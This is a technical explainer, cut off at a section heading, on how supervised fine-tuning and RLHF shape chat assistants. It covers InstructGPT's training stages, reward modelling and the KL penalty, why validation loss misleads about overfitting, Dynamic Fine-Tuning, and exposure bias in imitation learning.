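# Supervised fine-tuning on chat data: overfitting, creativity, and what RLHF adds

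## How a chat assistant is trained in two stages

Developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a language model into a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. They start with a base model, a neural network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In SFT, which normally comes first, the developer trains the base model further on example answers to prompts, called demonstrations, so that it produces similar answers. In RLHF, people compare answers the model has produced, and the developer trains it towards the kind they prefer. A common explanation for adding RLHF is that SFT alone gives a helpful assistant that overfits its examples, generalises poorly and lacks creativity, and that RLHF corrects these problems.

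### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Nothing in this procedure marks the prompt as a request, so if the prompt is a question, the model produces whatever tends to follow such a question in its training text, which often isn't an answer.

CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, may add "(2 points)" when asked for the capital of France, because the question looks like a line from an exam. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, that a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might bring back similar requests about climate change and the big bang. A page of writing exercises would continue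 the same way. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike explained that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. After further training, the same request produced an answer that began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

A pretrained model can often answer questions before it is trained to chat. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its variables was for. The output printed in the paper was four multiple-choice options with no answer, but GPT-3 did answer about half the time on repeated tries. Putting a few worked examples before the question also helped, and two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such prefix. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022)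 described the later training as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do. The amount of computation fits that description, since pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while SFT on the largest model took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60.

### Supervised fine-tuning: copying demonstrations

InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, is the standard example of the two-stage procedure. OpenAI later said it trained the first ChatGPT with the same methods. For InstructGPT, the company used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, who wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 training prompts.

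Contractors wrote 11,295 of those prompts and customers supplied 1,430, because people seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3 and the project needed some to begin with. The total also overstates the variety, because the researchers made several training items out of one instruction by swapping the examples that accompanied it. The demonstrations were short, with half of those for the contractors' own prompts running to 18 tokens or fewer.

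Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a demonstration of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The SFT loss on that demonstration is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model predicts each token of the answer from the prompt and the earlier tokens of the demonstration ($y_{<t}$), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the writer used. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of these losses. Pretraining uses the same loss on different data, but in fine-tuning, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers and not users'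 questions.

The loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the text of one demonstration. If the demonstration begins "Paris is" and the model puts most of its probability on "The capital", the loss is high, even though both openings lead to a correct answer.

Ouyang and colleagues trained two kinds of SFT model on these data. They trained the SFT baseline used in their comparisons for 16 passes through the demonstrations. They started reinforcement learning from a different model, trained for only two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

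### The preference stage: learning from comparisons

For the next dataset, the contractors ranked answers instead of writing them. For each prompt, they ranked between four and nine model outputs, mostly from SFT models, from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so the 33,000 prompts produced many times that number of comparisons. Customers had written about 80% of these prompts. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while ranking.

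A person cannot rank every answer a model produces during training, and so the developer trains a second network to stand in. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ are its parameters. For a pair in which the contractor preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, its loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

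The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, which is also how often InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The loss is small when the model scored the preferred answer well above the other, and grows when it scored the preferred answer lower. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all pairs from a prompt.

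This way of tying scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Its predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every answer's score would change no prediction. A score has no meaning by itself, so the researchers shifted the scale to make the human demonstrations score 0 on average.

Reinforcement learning then needs prompts but no human answers. OpenAI took 31,000, all from customers. The model generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Over the whole run InstructGPT produced about 256,000 answers, or some eight per prompt. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and over the model's own answers, is

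$$r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the score. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The average of the logarithm is exactly that divergence. The penalty lowers the reward for an answer that has become more probable than it was under the SFT model, and the constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$, which leaves the model a good deal of room to change. The log ratio has to reach 50 before the penalty cancels one point of reward. For an answer of 100 tokens, this means that each token has become, on average, about 1.65 times as probable as before.

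*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so a model whose answers drift far from these can get high scores for text that no person would prefer. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the model may produce only a single high-scoring answer.

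OpenAI trained InstructGPT with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains another network alongside the assistant to estimate the score an answer will get. When an answer scores above the estimate, PPO raises the probability of its tokens, and when an answer scores below it, PPO lowers them. PPO also limits how much an update can gain by changing any token's probability, which keeps a few lucky answers from changing the model abruptly. OpenAI added some next-token training on pretraining text during this phase, because the model had otherwise become worse on several academic benchmarks. The name InstructGPT refers to the version with that addition.

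Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs. It uses the pairwise loss above, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ in place of the score. DPO has the same penalised objective as RLHF, but the model generates no new answers during training.

Describing training as two stages is now a simplification. Tülu 3, a 2024 open recipe that Lambert co-wrote, used about a million SFT examples, most of them machine-written, then about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. Many later recipes repeat the stages several times, or train specialist models and merge them. Copying examples and learning from judgements of answers are still distinct operations in these recipes.

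### The argument and its premises

The account at the start of this section is really four claims:

1. SFT makes a base model helpful.
2. SFT overfits the model to its demonstrations, so that it generalises poorly to prompts of other kinds.
3. SFT limits the model's creativity.
4. A preference stage supplies what SFT leaves missing.

Versions of it are easy to find in teaching material. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, writes in its explainer that SFT teaches a model to mimic ideal responses, whereas RLHF aims to make it generalise beyond specific examples. The explainer gives three reasons why adding RLHF works better than SFT alone. First, most prompts have many good answers, so training on one can penalise other good answers. Second, comparisons add negative feedback to demonstrations that show only what to do. Third, demonstrations are expensive, and adding more helps less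 after some tens of thousands.

CSET instead emphasises that SFT can teach a model to match human performance, including human errors, but not to exceed it, and that the standard methods give developers no way to train against especially bad outputs. This limit on skill could apply even to a model that generalises well. Lambert says directly that RLHF "generalizes far better across domains" than instruction fine-tuning, because SFT trains the model token by token towards a specific response, while RLHF works on whole responses and on what makes one better than another. Neither BlueDot Impact nor CSET explicitly mentions creativity. BlueDot comes closest when it says that SFT penalises good answers that differ from the example, but that doesn't by itself show that the model lacks ideas.

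Each of the four claims can be true while others are false. For example, a model might generalise very well to unfamiliar prompts but still give nearly the same answer every time someone asks for a story. Even the second claim combines two claims, one of which can be true without the other. InstructGPT's SFT models overfitted by one standard measure after a single pass through the data, yet people preferred the answers of models trained for longer.

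Researchers also measure helpfulness, generalisation and creativity differently. They usually measure helpfulness by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline's. A high win rate doesn't show that a model generalises well or is creative. Generalisation is measured by the gap between performance on inputs like the training data and performance on other kinds of input. Creativity is harder to measure, so researchers often use output diversity, which is how much a model's answers differ from one another, as a proxy.

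The fourth claim is the broadest, because "what SFT leaves missing" covers helpfulness, generalisation and creativity. A preference stage could improve the first two and make the third worse. The KL penalty is meant to preserve variety, which shows that people who work on these methods consider this a real risk. The claim also needs a fair comparison, because InstructGPT's preference stage introduced new prompts as well as a new training method. Customers wrote about 11% of the prompts for SFT, 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning, so the change in prompts may account for part of any improvement on customers' requests.

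## What overfitting means when many answers are good

Overfitting usually means that a model has adapted to its training examples in ways that make it worse on new ones. The standard check is to hold some examples back and measure the loss on them during training. This works well for a classifier of cat and dog photographs, because each photograph has one correct label. But a chat prompt can have thousands of good answers, and a held-out demonstration records only one. The claim that SFT overfits can therefore mean three different things.

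Overfitting can mean that validation loss, the average loss on held-out demonstrations, has started to rise. It can also mean that the model has memorised wording and repeats long stretches of its training text, or that it answers new prompts worse than it did earlier in training. Each can happen without the others, and only the last directly concerns the assistant's quality.

### InstructGPT's sixteen epochs

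InstructGPT's SFT models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch (a full pass through the training data), which is when the textbook advice is to stop training. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs because the extra passes raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. They then chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts, ignoring validation loss.

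Memorized answers can't explain the improvement. OpenAI split the customers' prompts by user, so the held-out prompts came from people who had contributed nothing to the training data. But they were still the same general kind of request, so the result doesn't show how the models would have handled unfamiliar kinds.

The same project's reward model also overfit, and this did harm. The researchers first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, where a single answer could appear in up to eight of them, and the model overfit in one pass. When they instead processed all of a prompt's comparisons together, validation loss and accuracy both improved greatly. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so a reward model that assigns high probability to the wrong one makes more mistakes, whereas a chat model's answer can differ from the demonstration and still be good.

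### Ten good café names

Suppose a user asks for a café name, and ten names are equally good. The model gives each a probability of 0.1. Training then repeats a demonstration containing one of the names until that name has a probability of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, though every answer the model can give is still good.

If a held-out demonstration uses one of the other nine names, the loss on it has risen from 2.30 to 4.61 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The model has become less varied, which its entropy measures:

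$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, gives the effective number of answers. It is 10 for ten equally likely names, and it falls to about 1.65 after training.

A third model shows the problem with validation loss more clearly. It spreads its probability evenly over sixty names, but only the same ten are good.

| | Ten good names, evenly | Mostly one good name | Sixty names, ten of them good |
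|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good answer | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Loss on the demonstrated name | 2.30 | 0.09 | 4.09 |
| Loss on another good name | 2.30 | 4.61 | 4.09 |
| Average loss over the ten good names | 2.30 | 4.15 | 4.09 |
| Effective number of answers | 10 | 1.65 | 60 |

If held-out demonstrations use the ten good café names equally often, the model that gives a bad name five times out of six has a slightly lower validation loss than the model that never gives one. A judge who reads one answer from each would strongly prefer the model with the higher loss. Its higher loss reflects a real change, since it would now give 910 out of every 1,000 users the same name, but nobody who sees a single answer would notice.

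The example shows that InstructGPT's two results are compatible, but it doesn't prove that they arose this way. Real models also start with some probability on bad answers. Further training may reduce that probability, which would improve the ratings, while also concentrating the remaining probability on fewer good answers.

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024), Carlsson, Liu and colleagues produced this kind of concentration on purpose. They trained base models for 20 epochs on 2,000 short passages, until the training loss was close to zero. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on other texts rose from 13 to 103. The average probability of the model's top choice for the next token rose from 48% to 74%, and it stayed high even where that choice didn't match the text. Yet in passages of 256 tokens, people rated the model's continuation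 at least as good as the original human-written one 43% of the time, up from 26% before this training.

Much of that gain came from reducing repetition. The models always took the most probable token, which tends to make base models get stuck repeating a sentence. With random sampling, which avoids most of the repetition, the original model reached 38%, and it did as well as the overfitted model in passages of 128 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that perplexity can become nearly eight times as high while people like the text at least as much, but not that overfitting makes a model a better writer in general.

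Validation loss can also mislead when a model chooses between fixed options. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that, in pretraining, accuracy on multiple-choice tests kept improving after validation loss started rising. These tests compare the loss on the right option with the loss on the wrong ones. If the loss on the right option rises from 2 to 3 while the loss on a wrong one rises from 3 to 6, the model predicts the text less well but favors the right option more strongly, because the gap between the two losses has grown from 1 to 3.

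### How well validation loss predicts quality

InstructGPT's result has held up on newer models. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on four business tasks with 5,000 examples each, in separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. In every setting, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, but scores from an automated judge held steady or rose through eight epochs. The judge wasn't fully independent, because the researchers had revised the training examples until they passed the same evaluation.

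Models that act over several steps show a similar pattern. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs that trained a model to imitate a stronger one, but the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that solved the most tasks always came from the third epoch or later.

The most extreme results come from training on long written-out reasoning. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the number of training updates fixed and varied how many times each example was repeated. Olmo3-7B, an open base model, averaged 39% on three hard maths and science tests after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Validation loss rose substantially with repetition. Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers, since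 an unfinished answer can't be marked correct. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers before running out of space, compared with 89% after 32 epochs.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared ways of choosing a checkpoint in 75 small training runs, mostly on maths. Validation loss was a poor guide in these runs, though choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss gave accuracy only 0.76 percentage points lower, on average, than keeping the last one. Choosing by checking the models' generated answers worked better than using the loss, but it had no clear advantage over keeping the last checkpoint.

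Validation loss can also fall while a model gets worse at its task. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) describes models trained on people's real comments together with labels for the positions those people held. After one epoch, the average validation loss had fallen from 4.35 to 2.51, which means the models had become much better at predicting the wording of comments. But they identified the right position 19.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the base model.

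Developers still have good reason to track validation loss. When O'Neill and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size, keeping the model, data and training method fixed, runs with lower loss generally got better scores from the judge. The rank correlations between loss and score ranged from −0.38 to −0.88. Loss was therefore useful for choosing those two settings, even though it was misleading about how many epochs to train.

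Validation loss may also be more informative when variety matters. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) measures the share of coding problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts, which rewards trying different approaches. The epoch with the lowest validation loss was among the best by this measure, but the differences were small. On one benchmark, the share was 88.4% after both the first and second epochs and 87.2% after the third.

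### Memorised wording

*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) uses a strict test for memorised wording. The test gives the model between 12 and 20 tokens from a training example and lets it continue with the most probable token at each step. The example counts as memorised if the model's next 20 tokens exactly match those in the example.

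Slack and Al Moubayed trained models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before validation loss or task performance reached its best. A developer who stops at the lowest validation loss may therefore already have a model that can reproduce private or copyrighted training text. Shorter matches can give an earlier warning, because examples that the model was about to memorise usually already shared more runs of four to six tokens with its output than other examples did. Stopping when the average score for such matches passed 20 out of 100 reduced memorisation with little loss of performance.

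A model may be able to recite a training example when given its opening without reciting it in answer to a different question. Fewer than 2% of the texts from Carlsson and colleagues' overfitted models shared more than 10 consecutive tokens with the training data, although the longest copied stretch was 40 tokens. People liked the texts about as much when the researchers blocked the models from copying. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, most models were at or near their peak accuracy when they could predict almost every token of their training examples.

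According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), text that a model memorises in fine-tuning often remains after RLHF, but there is little evidence that models memorise the data used for reward modelling or reinforcement learning. The choice of demonstrations therefore matters for privacy even if RLHF follows.

### Why training pushes hardest on unlikely tokens

The narrowing in the café example follows from the slope of the loss. Before each token, the model computes a score $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

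$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the demonstration continues with token $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v \quad \text{for } v \neq y$$

Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss. The demonstrated token's logit gets an upward push of $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives that token. The push is 0.99 when the probability is 0.01 and 0.09 when it is 0.91. Every other token's logit gets a downward push equal to that token's probability.

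If each café name is a single token, the first update pushes the demonstrated name up by 0.9 and the other nine down by 0.1 each. Those nine go down because they were probable, regardless of their quality. If the training data contained all ten names equally often, the pushes would cancel and the probabilities would stay even. The model narrows because it is trained many times on one answer to the prompt, and most prompts in a typical chat dataset have just one demonstration.

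The calculation also doesn't account for why a token was unlikely. For a given probability, the push is the same whether the demonstrator used one of many acceptable words, made a typing error, or stated a fact the model hadn't learned.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that this emphasis on unlikely tokens is a major reason why SFT generalises less well than reinforcement learning. They start by rewriting the SFT update as if the model were learning from its own answers. For a demonstration $y^*$,

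$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

On the right-hand side, the model samples an answer $y$ and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The update divides that reward by the answer's probability, so an exact match with a probability of one in a thousand counts a thousand times as much as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues blame this weight for unstable training and for overfitting to rare examples.

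The identity is correct but exaggerates the instability. The model would sample that answer only once in a thousand tries, which exactly offsets the weight, and SFT doesn't sample at all. As shown above, the slope for any logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The remaining concern is that most of the SFT update comes from tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which may be a bad use of training.

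Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\, \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The operator $\text{sg}$, for "stop gradient", makes training treat the multiplier as a constant. The change takes one line of code. The push on the demonstrated token becomes $p_y(1-p_y)$.

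| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

DFT makes its largest updates on tokens that are already plausible under the model and almost none on those that are very unlikely. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens that still had very low probabilities after training were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", where a different choice would often have worked just as well.

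After training on 100,000 worked solutions, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6% on five maths benchmarks with DFT, compared with 18.0% with SFT and 15.9% before fine-tuning. SFT made the model worse on one set of olympiad problems, where it scored 15.9% before fine-tuning, 12.6% with SFT and 27.1% with DFT. On a coding test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.2% before fine-tuning, 54.9% with SFT and 67.7% with DFT. Models that began with little mathematical ability gained less, with Llama-3.2-3B reaching 4.7% with DFT and 3.2% with SFT.

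These gains don't fully confirm the theory. The theory is derived for the probability of a whole answer, but when Wu and colleagues weighted the loss by that probability, the average score was 15.8%, no better than without training. Only the version that weighted each token separately worked well. The maths tests also sampled from the model's full distribution, which favours a model that puts less probability on unlikely tokens, so part of the gain may come from sharper predictions.

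DFT works poorly when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The model initially assigns a low probability to facts it hasn't learned, so DFT barely trains on them.

DFT also doesn't protect variety. It multiplies the slope of $\log p$ by $p$, which gives the slope of $p$ itself, so DFT in effect maximises the average probability of the demonstrated tokens. If one café name appears in 11% of the demonstrations and the others in slightly under 10% each, that average is highest when the model always gives the most common name, whereas ordinary SFT would train the model to give each name as often as it appears in the demonstrations.

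Later methods try to separate useful unlikely tokens from noise. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that probability alone can't distinguish a difficult reasoning step from a stray word. Some of the methods it covers therefore also use entropy, and give more weight to improbable tokens where the model was confident of a different one. Others train only on the tokens with the highest loss, and at least one trains only on the most probable tokens. Researchers haven't settled which tokens SFT should learn from, and most of this work, like the main tests of DFT, concerns reasoning problems with checkable answers rather than open-ended chat.

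### When overfitting does harm answers

Memorised wording makes an answer worse when it replaces a response to the prompt. *Vectorizing Classical Tamil* (2026) describes a small model, not a chat assistant, that was trained to write commentaries on classical verses. Its developers kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but the model had still learned the style of the commentaries without learning to connect them to the verses. Of the five commentaries on new verses that the developers inspected, four began with the same phrase, and several passages were copied word for word from commentaries on unrelated verses.

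Too much repetition can also reduce accuracy. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, Olmo3-7B stayed at about 38% accuracy from 16 epochs to 128, but the smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at 29% at eight epochs and fell to 12% at 128. Because the number of updates was fixed, runs with more epochs used fewer distinct examples (400 at 128 epochs, against 6,400 at eight), so a lack of variety in the data may explain some of the decline.

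More often, the damage appears outside the task the developer is measuring. O'Neill and colleagues also ran IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those about format and length. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. After training on one of the business tasks, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight, though the judge's scores for the task itself did not decline. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the settings, most steeply on tasks that relied heavily on instructions. Replacing a repeated pass with new data lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

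Losing variety becomes a problem if reinforcement learning comes next, because that stage can only reward answers the model produces. Yu and colleagues report that early SFT checkpoints tend to be better starting points for reinforcement learning, even when later ones score higher before it, and that validation loss can help identify these early checkpoints. InstructGPT started reinforcement learning from a model fine-tuned for two epochs, which is consistent with this finding. In the café example, the narrowed model would give the same name in all four samples about 69% of the time, and the reward model would then score them equally.

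## What copying example answers cannot teach

Some objections to SFT concern what demonstrations can teach at all, so they would apply even to a model that had learned its demonstrations well without overfitting. Several come from research on imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task such as driving by copying an expert. The simplest form of imitation learning is called behaviour cloning, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) shows that SFT is mathematically equivalent to it if each token counts as an action.

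### A wrong fact can cost as little as a synonym

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives three reasons why a model trained to copy human summaries may still write poor ones. The loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It rewards the model for copying bad demonstrations as well as good ones. The model may also do worse when it continues its own text instead of a person's.

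Suppose a demonstration reads "The train leaves at nine". One model splits its probability evenly between "leaves" and "departs" and gives "nine" 99%. Another gives "leaves" 99% but splits evenly between "nine" and "ten". Both have a total loss of 0.70 on those two words, but the second model gives half its users the wrong departure time, which could make them miss the train.

With enough data and a capable enough model, this problem would disappear. The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the demonstrators do, so if they never state a wrong time, neither will a perfect copy. The loss also limits how often an imperfect copy can be wrong. If the demonstrators never give a false answer and the model gives one with probability $q$, its average loss on whole answers is at least $-\log(1-q)$ above the minimum. A model within 0.01 nats of the minimum can therefore be wrong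 at most 1% of the time. But a loss 3 nats above the minimum could mean that the model is wrong 95% of the time, or only that its wording differs slightly from the demonstrators' over a few hundred tokens.

Bad demonstrations are a simpler problem. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, with wrong answers for one subset. The training loss fell and settled as usual, but accuracy on that subset declined. Removing the wrong answers would fix this, provided someone can recognise them.

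### One answer in place of many

Probably the best-known complaint about SFT is that it penalises good answers for differing from the demonstration. Goldberg (2023), in an essay on why chat models need reinforcement learning, calls this intuitive but not very convincing, because supervised training works well in practice. He also gives a less familiar version, in which the model can already produce an equally good answer in other words, but the demonstrator's phrasing may be hard for it to learn, so some of the training goes into needless changes of wording.

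In the café example, the model's range of names narrowed because it trained repeatedly on one answer to one prompt. A dataset with a thousand different café prompts, each answered once by a different person, would show the model a wide range of names. Unless it memorised which answer went with each prompt, it would do best by spreading its probability over many names. The loss of variety therefore depends on how varied the demonstrations are and how often training repeats them.

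### Nothing marks an answer as bad

SFT makes alternatives to the demonstrated answer less likely, whether they are good or bad. Goldberg considers this lack of negative feedback a stronger argument and supports it with a result from learning theory. A teacher can mislead a learner who sees only demonstrations by leaving out important examples, but this is much harder when the learner can propose answers and the teacher truthfully says whether they are correct.

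Suppose every demonstration about a painkiller gives the adult dose because nobody thought to include a question about a child. The demonstrations fit the rule "give the adult dose" as well as the rule "give the dose for the patient's age". If the model gives the adult dose for a six-year-old and a person marks the answer as wrong, that single judgement rules out the first rule.

One demonstration about a child would have had the same effect, so more data can close any gap the developer knows about. Judging the model's own answers has the advantage of revealing gaps nobody had noticed, but someone still has to ask the model about a child. A base model has also read a great deal about medicine before SFT begins, so it depends less on its teacher than the learner in the theory does.

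### Continuing its own text

During SFT, the model predicts each token based on the demonstrator's preceding text. In use, it continues text it has generated itself, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Similarly, someone who learned to drive only by watching perfect driving would never have seen how to get back from the edge of the road.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the standard bounds. Consider a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. If the copy differs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, then

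$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

A task with $T$ steps has $T$ chances for a mistake, each with a probability of about $\epsilon$, and one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. Multiplying these gives a bound of about $T^2\epsilon$ on the expected number of spoiled steps. This is the worst case, but for some tasks the number does grow with the square of the task's length.

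The bound is better when $\epsilon$ measures mistakes in the situations that the copy itself gets into:

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. Ross and colleagues introduced an algorithm called DAgger to train such a copy. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. DAgger doesn't help if even an expert couldn't recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, a learner that can query the expert does no better than one that only copies.

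Suppose a chat model has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake on each token. Its chance of writing 500 tokens without a mistake is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. How much a mistake harms the answer depends on what the model writes after it.

| Length of answer | Chance of no slip | Average bad tokens if the model never recovers | Average bad tokens if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 61% | 107 | 0.5 |
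| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 368 | 1 |

Language models often do recover from their own errors. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a model trained on Wikipedia continue either real articles or text it had written itself. Severe exposure bias should have made the continuations of real text much better, with a gap that widened for longer openings. But the BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with real text, differed by no more than 0.3%, and the gap didn't grow as the openings went from 20 to 60 tokens. Even when they scrambled the words of the openings, the model returned to fairly normal prose. These were small models, though, and BLEU wouldn't detect invented events in a fluent biography.

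The calculation also treats all tokens as equally important. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues from other researchers' measurements that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. If only 45 of the 500 tokens mattered, the chance of getting them all right at the same slip rate would be 96%. The true figure is probably lower, since the important tokens are likely to be harder.

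*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) raises a theoretical objection too. It analyses copying with the logarithmic loss that SFT uses, assuming that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that one set of parameters handles every step, and that the model can match the expert exactly. Under these conditions, the performance gap between the model and the expert grows in proportion to $T$, even without help from the expert during training. Longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from, so the slip rate per token can fall as answers get longer.

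People who write demonstrations answer in different ways, so chat data break the first assumption. Foster and colleagues prove that when experts' actions vary, error can again grow with the square of the sequence length, though it doesn't have to if mistakes are recoverable. Their only language experiment used small models that learned to close brackets in the right order. Errors increased with length, which they attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex model.

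Exposure bias seems to matter most when later steps build on earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models carrying out long tasks made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before they answered reduced it. In *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's reasoning became more vulnerable to its own deviations as it wrote.

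In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to correct themselves by inserting artificial errors, followed by corrections, into chains of reasoning. They trained the models to recognise and correct the errors, but not to produce them. Performance didn't improve significantly even on simple tasks, and a model that caught its own error often repeated it. The artificial errors differed too much from the ones the models made themselves.

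That result supports using on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained. It doesn't show that copying is the wrong objective, because DAgger also trains a learner to copy an expert. DAgger changes only the situations in which the expert demonstrates. With language models, the expert may be a larger model, whose help is less reliable. *Backtracking When It Strays* reports that the larger model's predictions also drifted as its input included more of the smaller model's flawed text.

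### Stating facts the model doesn't know

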